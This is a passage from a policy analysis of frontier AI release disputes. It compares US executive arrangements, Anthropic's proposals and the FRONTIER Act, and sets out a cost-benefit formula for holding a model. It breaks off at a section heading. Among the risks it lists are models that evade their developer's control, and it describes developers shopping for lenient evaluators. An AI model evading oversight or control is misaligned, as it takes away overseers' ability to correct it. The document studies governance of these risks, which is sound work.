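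Khan also warns about the order in which Congress might act. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Congress could do that in one vote, while CAISI's methods and staff would take years to build. If Congress overrode the state laws first, developers would be free of their state duties and might have no competent adviser until the federal evaluation worked.

### What the voluntary US arrangements do with an objection

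The federal government has so far asked for less than OpenAI proposes. On June 2, 2026, the date on OpenAI's blueprint, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

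The order has no procedure for objections. Government testers could presumably tell the developer about their doubts, and the developer could release the model anyway, since the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The dispute in the biological-weapons example might not come up, because the tests that decide which models are covered concern hacking.

However, the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the government used one of them. *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the export controls that suspended access to Fable 5 also covered Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that officials worked with the company on security before the models returned. A developer that hears an objection from government testers therefore has to consider whether another part of the government will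 act on it. Such advice may work much like a veto, without the published standards and deadlines that a formal veto could have.

The framework that followed in August did little to clear this up. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials went through it with the companies on August 4 and that those present agreed to the arrangement. The White House kept the text from the public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties about what Conner called a de facto licensing system.

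Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open ones. If so, it leaves out the releases that a developer can't take back. A month later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that people involved still didn't know who would review the models, so outsiders can't tell who would raise an objection or what would happen to it. OpenAI's plan would at least make the disagreement public, while under the framework it might remain between the company and a few officials.

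The third arrangement keeps the decision inside the company. On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company runs internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these and ensures the company fixes the problems they find.

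Unlike the executive order, the accord gives reviewers a way to raise an objection. If the outside evaluator in the example thought the safeguards inadequate, it could tell the board committee, whose directors could delay the launch if they took the doubt seriously. But the evaluator's task is to assess whether the company's controls work, which may not include judging whether a particular model is ready for release. The committee could also agree with the developer's staff that the patch had fixed the problem. Mascellino's account mentions no requirement that the release wait for the committee or that the company publish the disagreement.

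The evaluator also could not use the accord to sue over a broken promise, because the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could hear disputes that a company's directors had settled in the company's favor, but only if it gets the authority to hear them.

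## The case for making the government prove the objection

A middle view would place both the burden of action and the burden of proof on the government. It could stop a release only if it took up the objection itself and justified stopping the model. The developer could launch if no official acted, or if an official acted but failed to make the case.

Anthropic proposed two versions of this rule in 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, contains a third. All three require officials to justify a block, but they differ on how strong the justification must be and who judges it. When the evidence is inconclusive, as in the biological-weapons example, those differences could determine whether the government can act on the reviewer's doubt.

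### Why officials should have to justify a block

An administration that can keep a product off the market could use that power against the company that makes it, to punish a critic or win a concession that has nothing to do with safety. A threat might be enough, because a company about to launch will take it seriously. Bad reasons are harder to hide if officials have to present their evidence and defend it before someone independent.

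Supporters can point to the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had effectively shut down major models "without any public explanation". LawAI, a legal research group, called the move a de facto licensing regime and concluded that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper framework. It did not judge whether the suspension was wise, because that depended on how serious the model's flaw was. Outsiders had no way to check whether officials were right about the flaw.

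Anthropic has its own reasons to worry about arbitrary government decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company was also fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supply chain risk. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He also cited an older concern that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. Making officials write down their evidence won't give them that information, but it shows a developer or a judge what is missing.

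Amodei's model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison fits a blocking default better than it fits his company's proposals, because a manufacturer can't put a new airliner into service until the agency certifies it, and the agency doesn't have to prove that the aircraft is dangerous to withhold certification.

The argument from arbitrary power also covers only one kind of favoritism. If officials must give reasons only when they block a model, an official who wants to help a company can ignore an objection to its model without explaining why. Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency would treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its remedies in court. A developer under an order could therefore complain that a rival had escaped one, but a reviewer whose objection the agency had ignored would have no similar recourse.

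### What counts as a violation in Anthropic's framework

The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Every six months, these developers would report on their models' risks in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. An outside evaluator would review the report and publish any disagreement with its main claims. A government agency would then look for any of four violations.

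Three of the violations are procedural. The developer may have failed to produce the required documents or evaluation, used an evaluator that was unqualified or had a stake in the result, or given the evaluator too little time or access. The rule on time and access would help the evaluator that had finished only half its tests. OpenAI's plan would let the developer release the model once the deadline passed, while under Anthropic's plan the rushed evaluation would itself be grounds for action.

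Under the fourth violation, the agency could act if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with the safeguards working. The agency's power to act would then depend heavily on the reviewer's wording. If the reviewer in the example reported that it couldn't tell whether the safeguards would stop the next attack, it would not have found a significant risk, and the agency would have no grounds to act. The agency could act if the reviewer wrote, on the same evidence, that it considered the risk significant.

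An optional safeguard, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would further restrict the agency by letting it rely only on the four violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. If the developer had followed the procedures and admitted nothing, the government couldn't stop a release without the evaluator's support. This limits what a hostile official can do, but a government scientist who spotted a danger the evaluator missed would have to persuade the evaluator first. Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to do the evaluator's job, which would ease this problem.

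The remedies are fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The ban would therefore apply to the developer's next launch. The model in the example might be on sale for months before the evaluator's review of the next risk report gave the agency a reason to act.

Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to sue for any remedy instead of imposing it. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act first, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Court delays would therefore benefit the developer, as they would under ARI's emergency orders. Anthropic doesn't specify the period. It presents all of this as options for legislators, and says they could start with a lighter version and tighten it as models and evaluators improve.

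### What the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party. The House sent it to two committees the same day and had taken no further action as of September, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, has separate tracks for routine disagreements and emergencies. Licensed private verifiers would handle the routine track. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, and would report at least every six months.

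If the verifier recommended a fix, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. In the biological-weapons example, the opinion would record that the patch stopped one attack and that the verifier still doubted the safeguards. The opinion would reach a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 30 days of the developer's receiving the original report. The bill therefore creates a formal record of an unresolved objection but doesn't require the developer to delay deployment while anyone reviews it.

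The emergency track has more force. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model but doesn't have to, and may also act without a referral. Government scientists who saw such a risk when the verifier did not could therefore take their case straight to the Secretary. The narrower discretion Anthropic proposes would rule that out.

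The bill uses "imminent" more broadly than usual, defining an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Read literally, this doesn't require anyone to be planning an attack. The risk from a model with inadequate biological safeguards might qualify on the day the model is released. A developer would presumably argue for a narrower reading, since otherwise "imminent" adds very little.

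The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before that, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another one on the same facts. If the developer asks for a hearing within ten days, the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show that "adequate evidence supports the order".

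A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. If the Secretary does nothing, the order expires and the model can return. The government must therefore act to keep the model blocked, whereas ARI's ordinary hold continues if officials do nothing.

However, the burden of proof is lighter than it sounds. The Secretary can appoint the officer who conducts the hearing, so the department that issued the order is also the first to judge it. A federal court can then overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge who would have decided differently can still uphold the order if the Secretary had a reasonable basis for it.

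In the example, the Secretary could point out that the reviewer succeeded within a month, that the company failed to find the same attack, and that the patch was narrow. These facts may be adequate evidence of a material risk even though they don't prove that the next attack would work, and a court that defers to the Secretary might well accept them. The Secretary would also have to answer the developer's remark about textbooks, because the bill, like California's law, excludes publicly accessible information.

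The Secretary may issue a narrow order that restricts a model only for particular users or purposes, or only while specified safeguards are missing. The order must describe a fix if one exists. For example, a developer might have to block a range of biology questions until it had tested the safeguards against a wider set of attacks, but could keep selling access to the rest of the model. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could carry a prison sentence of up to ten years.

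The sponsors also address arbitrary power. The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill names the President among those it binds. A developer could sue over an order that bypassed the procedure. But an official could still try to avoid the procedure by citing another ground, such as a model's military value to a foreign government, so the protection depends on courts checking whether the stated reason is the real one.

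### Why Anthropic's draft bill is harder on the government

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

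The Commerce Department could not block a deployment itself, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public.

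An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, but it is closer to the framework's most restrictive options. The framework only suggested making the agency go to court, and its test was a significant risk, not necessarily an imminent one. The bill also seems to drop procedural failures as grounds for a block. Going by Politico's account, a developer that gave its evaluator too little time would not face a ban for that alone.

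Anthropic also objected to a stronger power for the Commerce Department in Senate negotiations, an ongoing injunction power, though it wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with the company had put a deal on hold.

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
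| Who may act | A government agency | The Secretary of Commerce | The Commerce Department |
| On what finding | One of four violations, including a significant catastrophic risk found by the developer or evaluator | An imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is "present or impending" | A foreseeable, imminent risk above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | The agency or a court, as legislators choose | The Secretary, then a court if the developer sues | A federal court |
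| Deference to the government | Left open | Considerable | None |
| For how long | Until the developer corrects the violation. Provisional measures lapse unless a court upholds them | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No fixed term reported |

Under the draft, the developer in the example would probably win. Commerce would have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent, using evidence that two competent technical teams disagree about. The judge couldn't simply defer to the department's experts, and if the judge remained unsure, Commerce would lose. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same uncertainty could leave an order standing. Both rules make the government justify itself, so the difference in outcome comes mostly from how much the court defers to the government.

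### Whether the evaluators can supply the proof

If the government must prove an objection, it needs good evidence, and much of that evidence will come from private evaluators. A weak evaluator might not raise the objection at all.

Under the leaked draft, evaluators would register with Commerce, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. But according to Hashim, the draft has no standards or licensing for evaluators, so they could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A ban on paying for a favorable result doesn't prevent this, because a company can hire a different evaluator the next year.

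Anthropic had described this danger in June as "evaluator shopping". Its framework suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on the rigor of their reasoning and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggests exploring licenses, paying evaluators from a common industry fund, and making their staff wait before taking jobs at AI companies. Random assignment is probably the strongest remedy because it stops developers from choosing their reviewers, but the framework recommends it only tentatively. The draft sets no standards for evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning about evaluator shopping.

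The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be licensed. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their testing methods for approval. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed this verification model and says it takes no money from corporations, supports the bill. Developers would still choose their own verifiers, so some shopping among the licensed firms could continue.

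The bill gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, so it relies mainly on the threat of losing their license to keep them from being lenient. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Raising an objection would therefore be safer than keeping quiet. But a nervous verifier could protect itself by objecting to almost everything. Under this bill, the extra objections would create paperwork without delaying the launch.

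Hashim adds that the leaked draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If evaluators found better ways to test biological safeguards, only Congress could require them. The draft would also override state laws on outside evaluation, which would remove another source of stricter standards.

### How high the bar should be

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft tells the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on sale. The threshold arguably covers that second harm when the government can prove the danger, since the court would weigh the two sides only after finding a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. But if the government could only partly demonstrate a serious danger, its case would fail at the threshold, and the court might never weigh the harm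 from leaving the model on sale.

Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. Hashim explains that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would also bar other agencies and officials from doing so. If so, the draft would replace several broader government powers with a single narrow one.

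Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, disputes part of this. He says the bill would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls (statement quoted in full in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That weakens Calvin's complaint, but it also weakens the bill as a protection against arbitrary power, because export controls were the tool officials used in June.

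Cimino argues more broadly that halting a model is a substantial power and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" before allowing it. He wants them to act quickly in an emergency, as they can when workplaces or chemicals pose urgent dangers. He concedes that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power. He also says that the draft translated the June framework for a few congressional offices and leaves out some things Anthropic would like in law.

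Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, rejects the comparison with workplace safety. He argues that a court can sensibly balance harms against benefits when the dangers are ordinary, but a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. He adds that even in workplace cases the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He would take the model down first and argue afterwards. He accepts that officials could abuse this, especially by making threats, and thinks the improvised June suspension did lasting damage to relations with US allies. He therefore proposes a formal suspension power that companies can quickly challenge in court.

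That is fairly close to the FRONTIER Act's provisional order, which also takes effect before the government has made its full case. Mowshowitz and Anthropic therefore disagree largely about timing. Both would have the government defend a block in court, but he would let the government act before it has won. The timing matters most for a model that people can download.

Critics also object to the size of the harm that the draft requires. Cimino points out that the figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's law, where they help define which dangers a large developer must assess and report. Under that law, a developer has less paperwork for a danger just below the threshold, but the draft uses the threshold to limit when the government can block a model. The government could not use that power against a model likely to cause $800 million in damage through a cyberattack, with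 no deaths. The threshold matters less in the biological-weapons example, because a working weapon could easily harm more than 50 people and the dispute would be about whether the risk was imminent.

Cimino says it is probably time to reconsider the thresholds. He also promises to revise the draft's language on state law so that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. This revision could answer some of Bullock's criticism. He offers only further discussion on the burden of proof.

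### What has changed since the draft leaked

Amodei's more recent proposals depart from the draft in how they treat state law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, names five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and welcomes a passage in which Amodei says a federal bill should mostly set a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas. A state could then perhaps give a reviewer's objection more force than Congress did.

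Embedded evaluators might matter more for the burden of proof. They would have access similar to employees', and Anthropic has begun working with some. A reviewer inside the company could find out why its testers missed the attack in the example and whether the patch fixed the cause. The government would then have better evidence to take to court, if the evaluators were free to share it.

Senate talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar could produce a different standard. According to Stan, the bill they were drafting in September would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the power to block a model depended on that duty, officials might only have to show that a company had been careless, which is easier than showing that a catastrophe was close. The developer in the example would have to explain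 why its testers missed an attack that an outsider found within a month. But the senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they were still arguing over who would run the tests.

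## When waiting costs more than releasing

A developer can err by releasing a dangerous model to the public or by withholding a safe one from people who would have used it. Much of the disagreement over defaults is about which mistake people fear more. A short calculation shows how likely it must be that the objection is right for a hold to make sense, and which facts change the answer most.

### How likely the reviewer has to be right

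Suppose the dispute will take T days to resolve, and the developer and its customers together lose c for each day the model is held. They then lose cT in total, whether or not the reviewer is right.

An immediate release costs nothing if the reviewer is wrong. If the reviewer is right, the weakness would cause harm H, but the developer can withdraw the model when the dispute ends, and this recall prevents a share r of the harm. The remaining loss is (1 − r)H. Let p be the chance that the reviewer is right. Averaged over many such disputes, releasing costs p(1 − r)H, so holding is worth it when

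p(1 − r)H > cT

The break-even value of p is cT divided by (1 − r)H.

H is the average harm if the safeguards are as weak as the reviewer in the biological-weapons example fears. It is an average because the reviewer could be right about the safeguards even if no one ever attempts an attack. If weak safeguards mean a 1-in-100 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, H is $10 billion.

In an illustrative case, releasing a model would cause $10 billion in harm if the objection is right, but a recall would prevent half of it, leaving a cost of $5 billion. Holding the model costs $20 million a day, or $600 million over a 30-day dispute. Holding therefore has the lower expected cost if the objection has more than a 12% chance of being right, so a hold would pay even if reviewers were wrong in seven disputes out of eight.

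The answer moves a long way when the dispute takes longer or a recall works better or worse:

| Share of the harm that a recall prevents | Break-even p, 30-day dispute | Break-even p, 180-day dispute |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 6% | 36% |
| Half (r = 0.5) | 12% | 72% |
| Nine-tenths (r = 0.9) | 60% | Above 100%, so a hold never pays |

### What a recall can undo

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, which suggests a high r and a weak case for holding back release. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the June export controls, and access began returning on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

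But r measures how much harm the recall prevents, not how fast the model goes offline. If criminals need the model every day to write fraudulent messages, switching it off stops most of the remaining damage. Someone who has already extracted instructions for a weapon, however, still has them after the shutdown. A dispute over fraud might therefore belong in the bottom row of the table and one over biological weapons near the top, even if both concern the same hosted model.

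The formula also leaves out the cost of a recall. Customers who have built products on a model lose it without warning. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's share prospectus, which says that measures like those in June could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome. If a recall cost $1 billion in the main example, the break-even would fall from 12% to 10%, because waiting to launch would avoid the risk of that expense.

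With published weights, r is close to zero, so the break-even in the 30-day example falls to 6%, half the figure for the hosted model. H probably also rises. Two of the developer's three safeguards, conversation screening and account closures, work only while the developer runs the service. People who download the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

A developer could host the model first and withhold only the weights until the dispute ends. Customers would lose much less, so c might fall to $2 million a day. A 30-day hold on the weights would then be worth it at any p above 0.6%. This works only when the objection is about publishing the weights. If the reviewer doubts the safeguards on the hosted version, hosting it creates the disputed risk.

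Holding a model doesn't remove all the danger either. Westover (2026) writes in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a piece for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that blocking deployments does nothing about poor security. An attacker could steal the model, or the methods for making it, while it sits unreleased. The hold then prevents less harm than the formula implies, so the break-even should be higher. How much higher depends on the company's security, which an outside reviewer may not have examined.

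### Slow reviewers and slow developers

An objection that justifies a 30-day hold may not justify a 180-day one. In the main example, the longer hold costs $3.6 billion, and the reviewer would need a 72% chance of being right to justify it.

That figure is probably too high, because a slow dispute also delays the recall. Suppose the harm builds up steadily while the model is on sale, reaching $5 billion by day 30 and the full $10 billion by day 60. Until day 60, the costs of holding and releasing grow in proportion, so the break-even stays at 12%. After that, only the cost of holding keeps growing, and the break-even reaches 36% by day 180. Delay still weakens the case for a hold, but by half as much as the table suggests.

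The formula also leads to bad decisions if people apply it to each extension separately. Money already lost to waiting can't be recovered, so a reviewer who needs another ten days has to justify only the next $200 million in losses. In the main example, that requires a 4% chance that the reviewer is right. The same argument works ten days later, and eighteen such extensions add up to a 180-day hold that nobody would have approved at the start. A firm end date prevents this, but officials have to set it before the hold begins.

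The developer also controls part of T, since it can be slow to grant access or answer questions. A deadline is fairer if it counts only the time when the reviewer has the access it asked for.

### What a day of waiting costs

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough sense of scale for c. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is about $185 million a day, so the illustrative $20 million is roughly 11% of the whole company's daily revenue. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts annualised revenue at about $81 billion by the end of October, or more than $220 million a day, so a cost estimate for a hold can go out of date within months.

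Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, calculates that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models at most six months old. A 30-day hold could therefore use up about a sixth of a new model's best earning period, and a 180-day hold could use up all of it. The company would lose less than 80% of its revenue during a hold because many customers would keep paying for the previous model. The loss would be the difference between what the two models earn, which outsiders can't see.

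Falling behind seems to hurt a developer's growth. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly attributes the slowdown to customers disliking three successive versions of its Opus model while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Still, revenue rose by more than $5 billion that quarter. A company that can grow this fast with less popular models can probably survive a month's delay to one launch, though a smaller developer with a single product might not.

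Lost revenue is a poor measure of what society loses when a release is held. If a customer moves to a rival during the hold, Anthropic loses the whole sale, but the customer loses only the difference between the two products. In other cases, revenue understates the loss. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Holding the new versions would have delayed some of those savings for customers.

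The largest claimed benefits are much harder to measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If every month of waiting delayed those cures by a month, an estimate of $20 million a day would be far too low. But holding one launch may delay medical research very little, particularly if scientists can keep using the previous model or a rival's.

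### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic provided a partial test of how much a single delay slows work. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from developing more capable models to projects such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend.

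This decision shows that a leading developer considered a delay of this length acceptable, though it wasn't a release hold. No reviewer had objected, Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and the company's current models stayed on sale. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the company's prospectus to mean that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, the company wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did.

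*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

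Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's place in a race and Lifland was estimating when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic's other research continued while the training run waited, so most of the six weeks wasn't lost.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up throughout the time when AI is speeding up its own development. In the group's model, the repeated wait delays full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends, delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that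 the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain.

These forecasts suggest that holding one public launch would barely slow AI as a whole, as long as the developer could keep using the model internally. The hold would hardly delay distant benefits such as new cures, but it would also give society almost no extra time to prepare for more dangerous systems. The case for it therefore has to rest on preventing harm from the model in dispute. Holds under ARI's proposal would also stop internal use, so repeated holds could slow research much more.

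It is unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Reuters (cited in Parekh 2026, *AI*). But the announcement included several other measures, and the shares had dipped below their initial offering price the week before. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay hurt it very little.

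### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula so far assumes that the dispute ends in the right answer. Suppose instead that whoever decides the dispute recognises a sound objection only half the time. The other half of the time, the model goes on sale after the hold and causes the same harm as it would have without one. The hold then prevents half as much harm for the same delay, so the break-even doubles from 12% to 24%.

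Westover doubts that today's reviewers would do even that well. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so he expects unprincipled judgments under heavy commercial pressure. Companies might carry on as before, but with reviewers' approval. He also worries about favoritism and holds that last too long. If he is right, spending money on better ways to resolve disputes could do more good than extending a hold.

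Pricing the harm causes a different problem, because the people who gain from a release are often not the people at risk. At the 12% break-even, a regulator following the formula would accept a 0.06% chance of the trillion-dollar catastrophe, after allowing for the half that a recall prevents. That is 60 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues used to illustrate an acceptable risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. Their limit does not depend on the cost of waiting. People who think a company should not risk strangers' lives to save itself $600 million will prefer such a limit, while people who count the lives a useful model might save will probably prefer the formula.

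A developer's calculation can differ sharply from society's. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If that were the most it could lose, a 1-in-100 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would cost the company about $1.5 billion on average, compared with $10 billion for society. With the other figures unchanged, its private break-even would be about 82%. Even a developer that expected to pay for all the harm it could afford would release the model in many cases where society would be better off waiting. This is a serious weakness in any advisory default that relies on liability.

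The hardest number to estimate is p. In the example, one specialist might put it at 5% and another at 40%. The formula can still help when the whole range falls on one side of the break-even. For a hosted model with r = 0.9 and a 30-day dispute, the break-even is 60%, so both specialists should favor release. With r = 0.5, they would disagree, and someone would have to make a judgment. Lifland expects such contested calls to be unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. He would still let the government make them, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public risks and benefits of their own products.

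The value of p can also change. Amodei objects to treating AI risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the odds depend on how carefully people build and test the models. A developer can lower p before launch if it uses a 30-day hold to find out why its testers missed the attack, but not if it spends the month arguing. The formula leaves out this possible reduction.

### When the possible harm is extreme

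The break-even probability falls in proportion as H, the average harm, rises. If H is $1 trillion, a 30-day hold in the main example is worth it at any p above 0.12%. If H is $100 trillion, the threshold is about 0.0012%, or 1 in 83,000. Human extinction has no obvious dollar value, and if H has no upper limit, any p above zero justifies a hold of any length.

This is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which nobody should take an action that might cause catastrophic, irreversible harm until they have shown it to be safe. (A weaker form holds only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing.) In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI policy as a whole. She calls the stakes of over-regulating "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating. She also sees little risk that a society that stopped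 AI would fail to restart it.

The usual reply is that the strong principle would forbid almost anything, since nobody can show that even a new chemistry course has no chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The principle could also forbid the hold, because waiting could have extreme consequences too. Westover, who wants AI development to slow down, concedes that pausing too long could let an adversary build powerful AI first. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to human existence. On this view, AI progress depends on investment, and a pause would probably scare investors away and cause an "AI winter" from which progress might not recover.

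Grace and wolajacy are arguing about whether to stop AI, and neither argument applies easily to delaying one model by a month. Investors are unlikely to abandon AI because one launch is delayed, and a single launch is unlikely to decide whether humanity survives. Extreme values of H belong in a release dispute only if the reviewer can explain how this model could lead to the extreme outcome and why releasing it would make that outcome more likely.

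What is already available often matters more than the size of the catastrophe. If a rival sells an equally capable model with the same weakness, an attacker can use that one, so holding back the new model prevents little harm, however large H is. The developer's remark about textbooks is a version of this argument, and it would be a good one if the textbooks contained everything the reviewer recovered. But if the new model would be the first model with this capability whose weights anyone could download, even a small p could justify waiting.

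## Which objections should be able to stop a release

When specialists disagree widely about whether a reviewer is right, a calculation can't settle the dispute. If only some objections can stop a release, officials need a way to identify them before anyone knows who is right. They could consider how severe the harm would be, how strong the evidence is, whether the safety case depends on the disputed claim, who is objecting, or whether the reviewer has named something that would resolve the objection.

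### Five ways to sort objections

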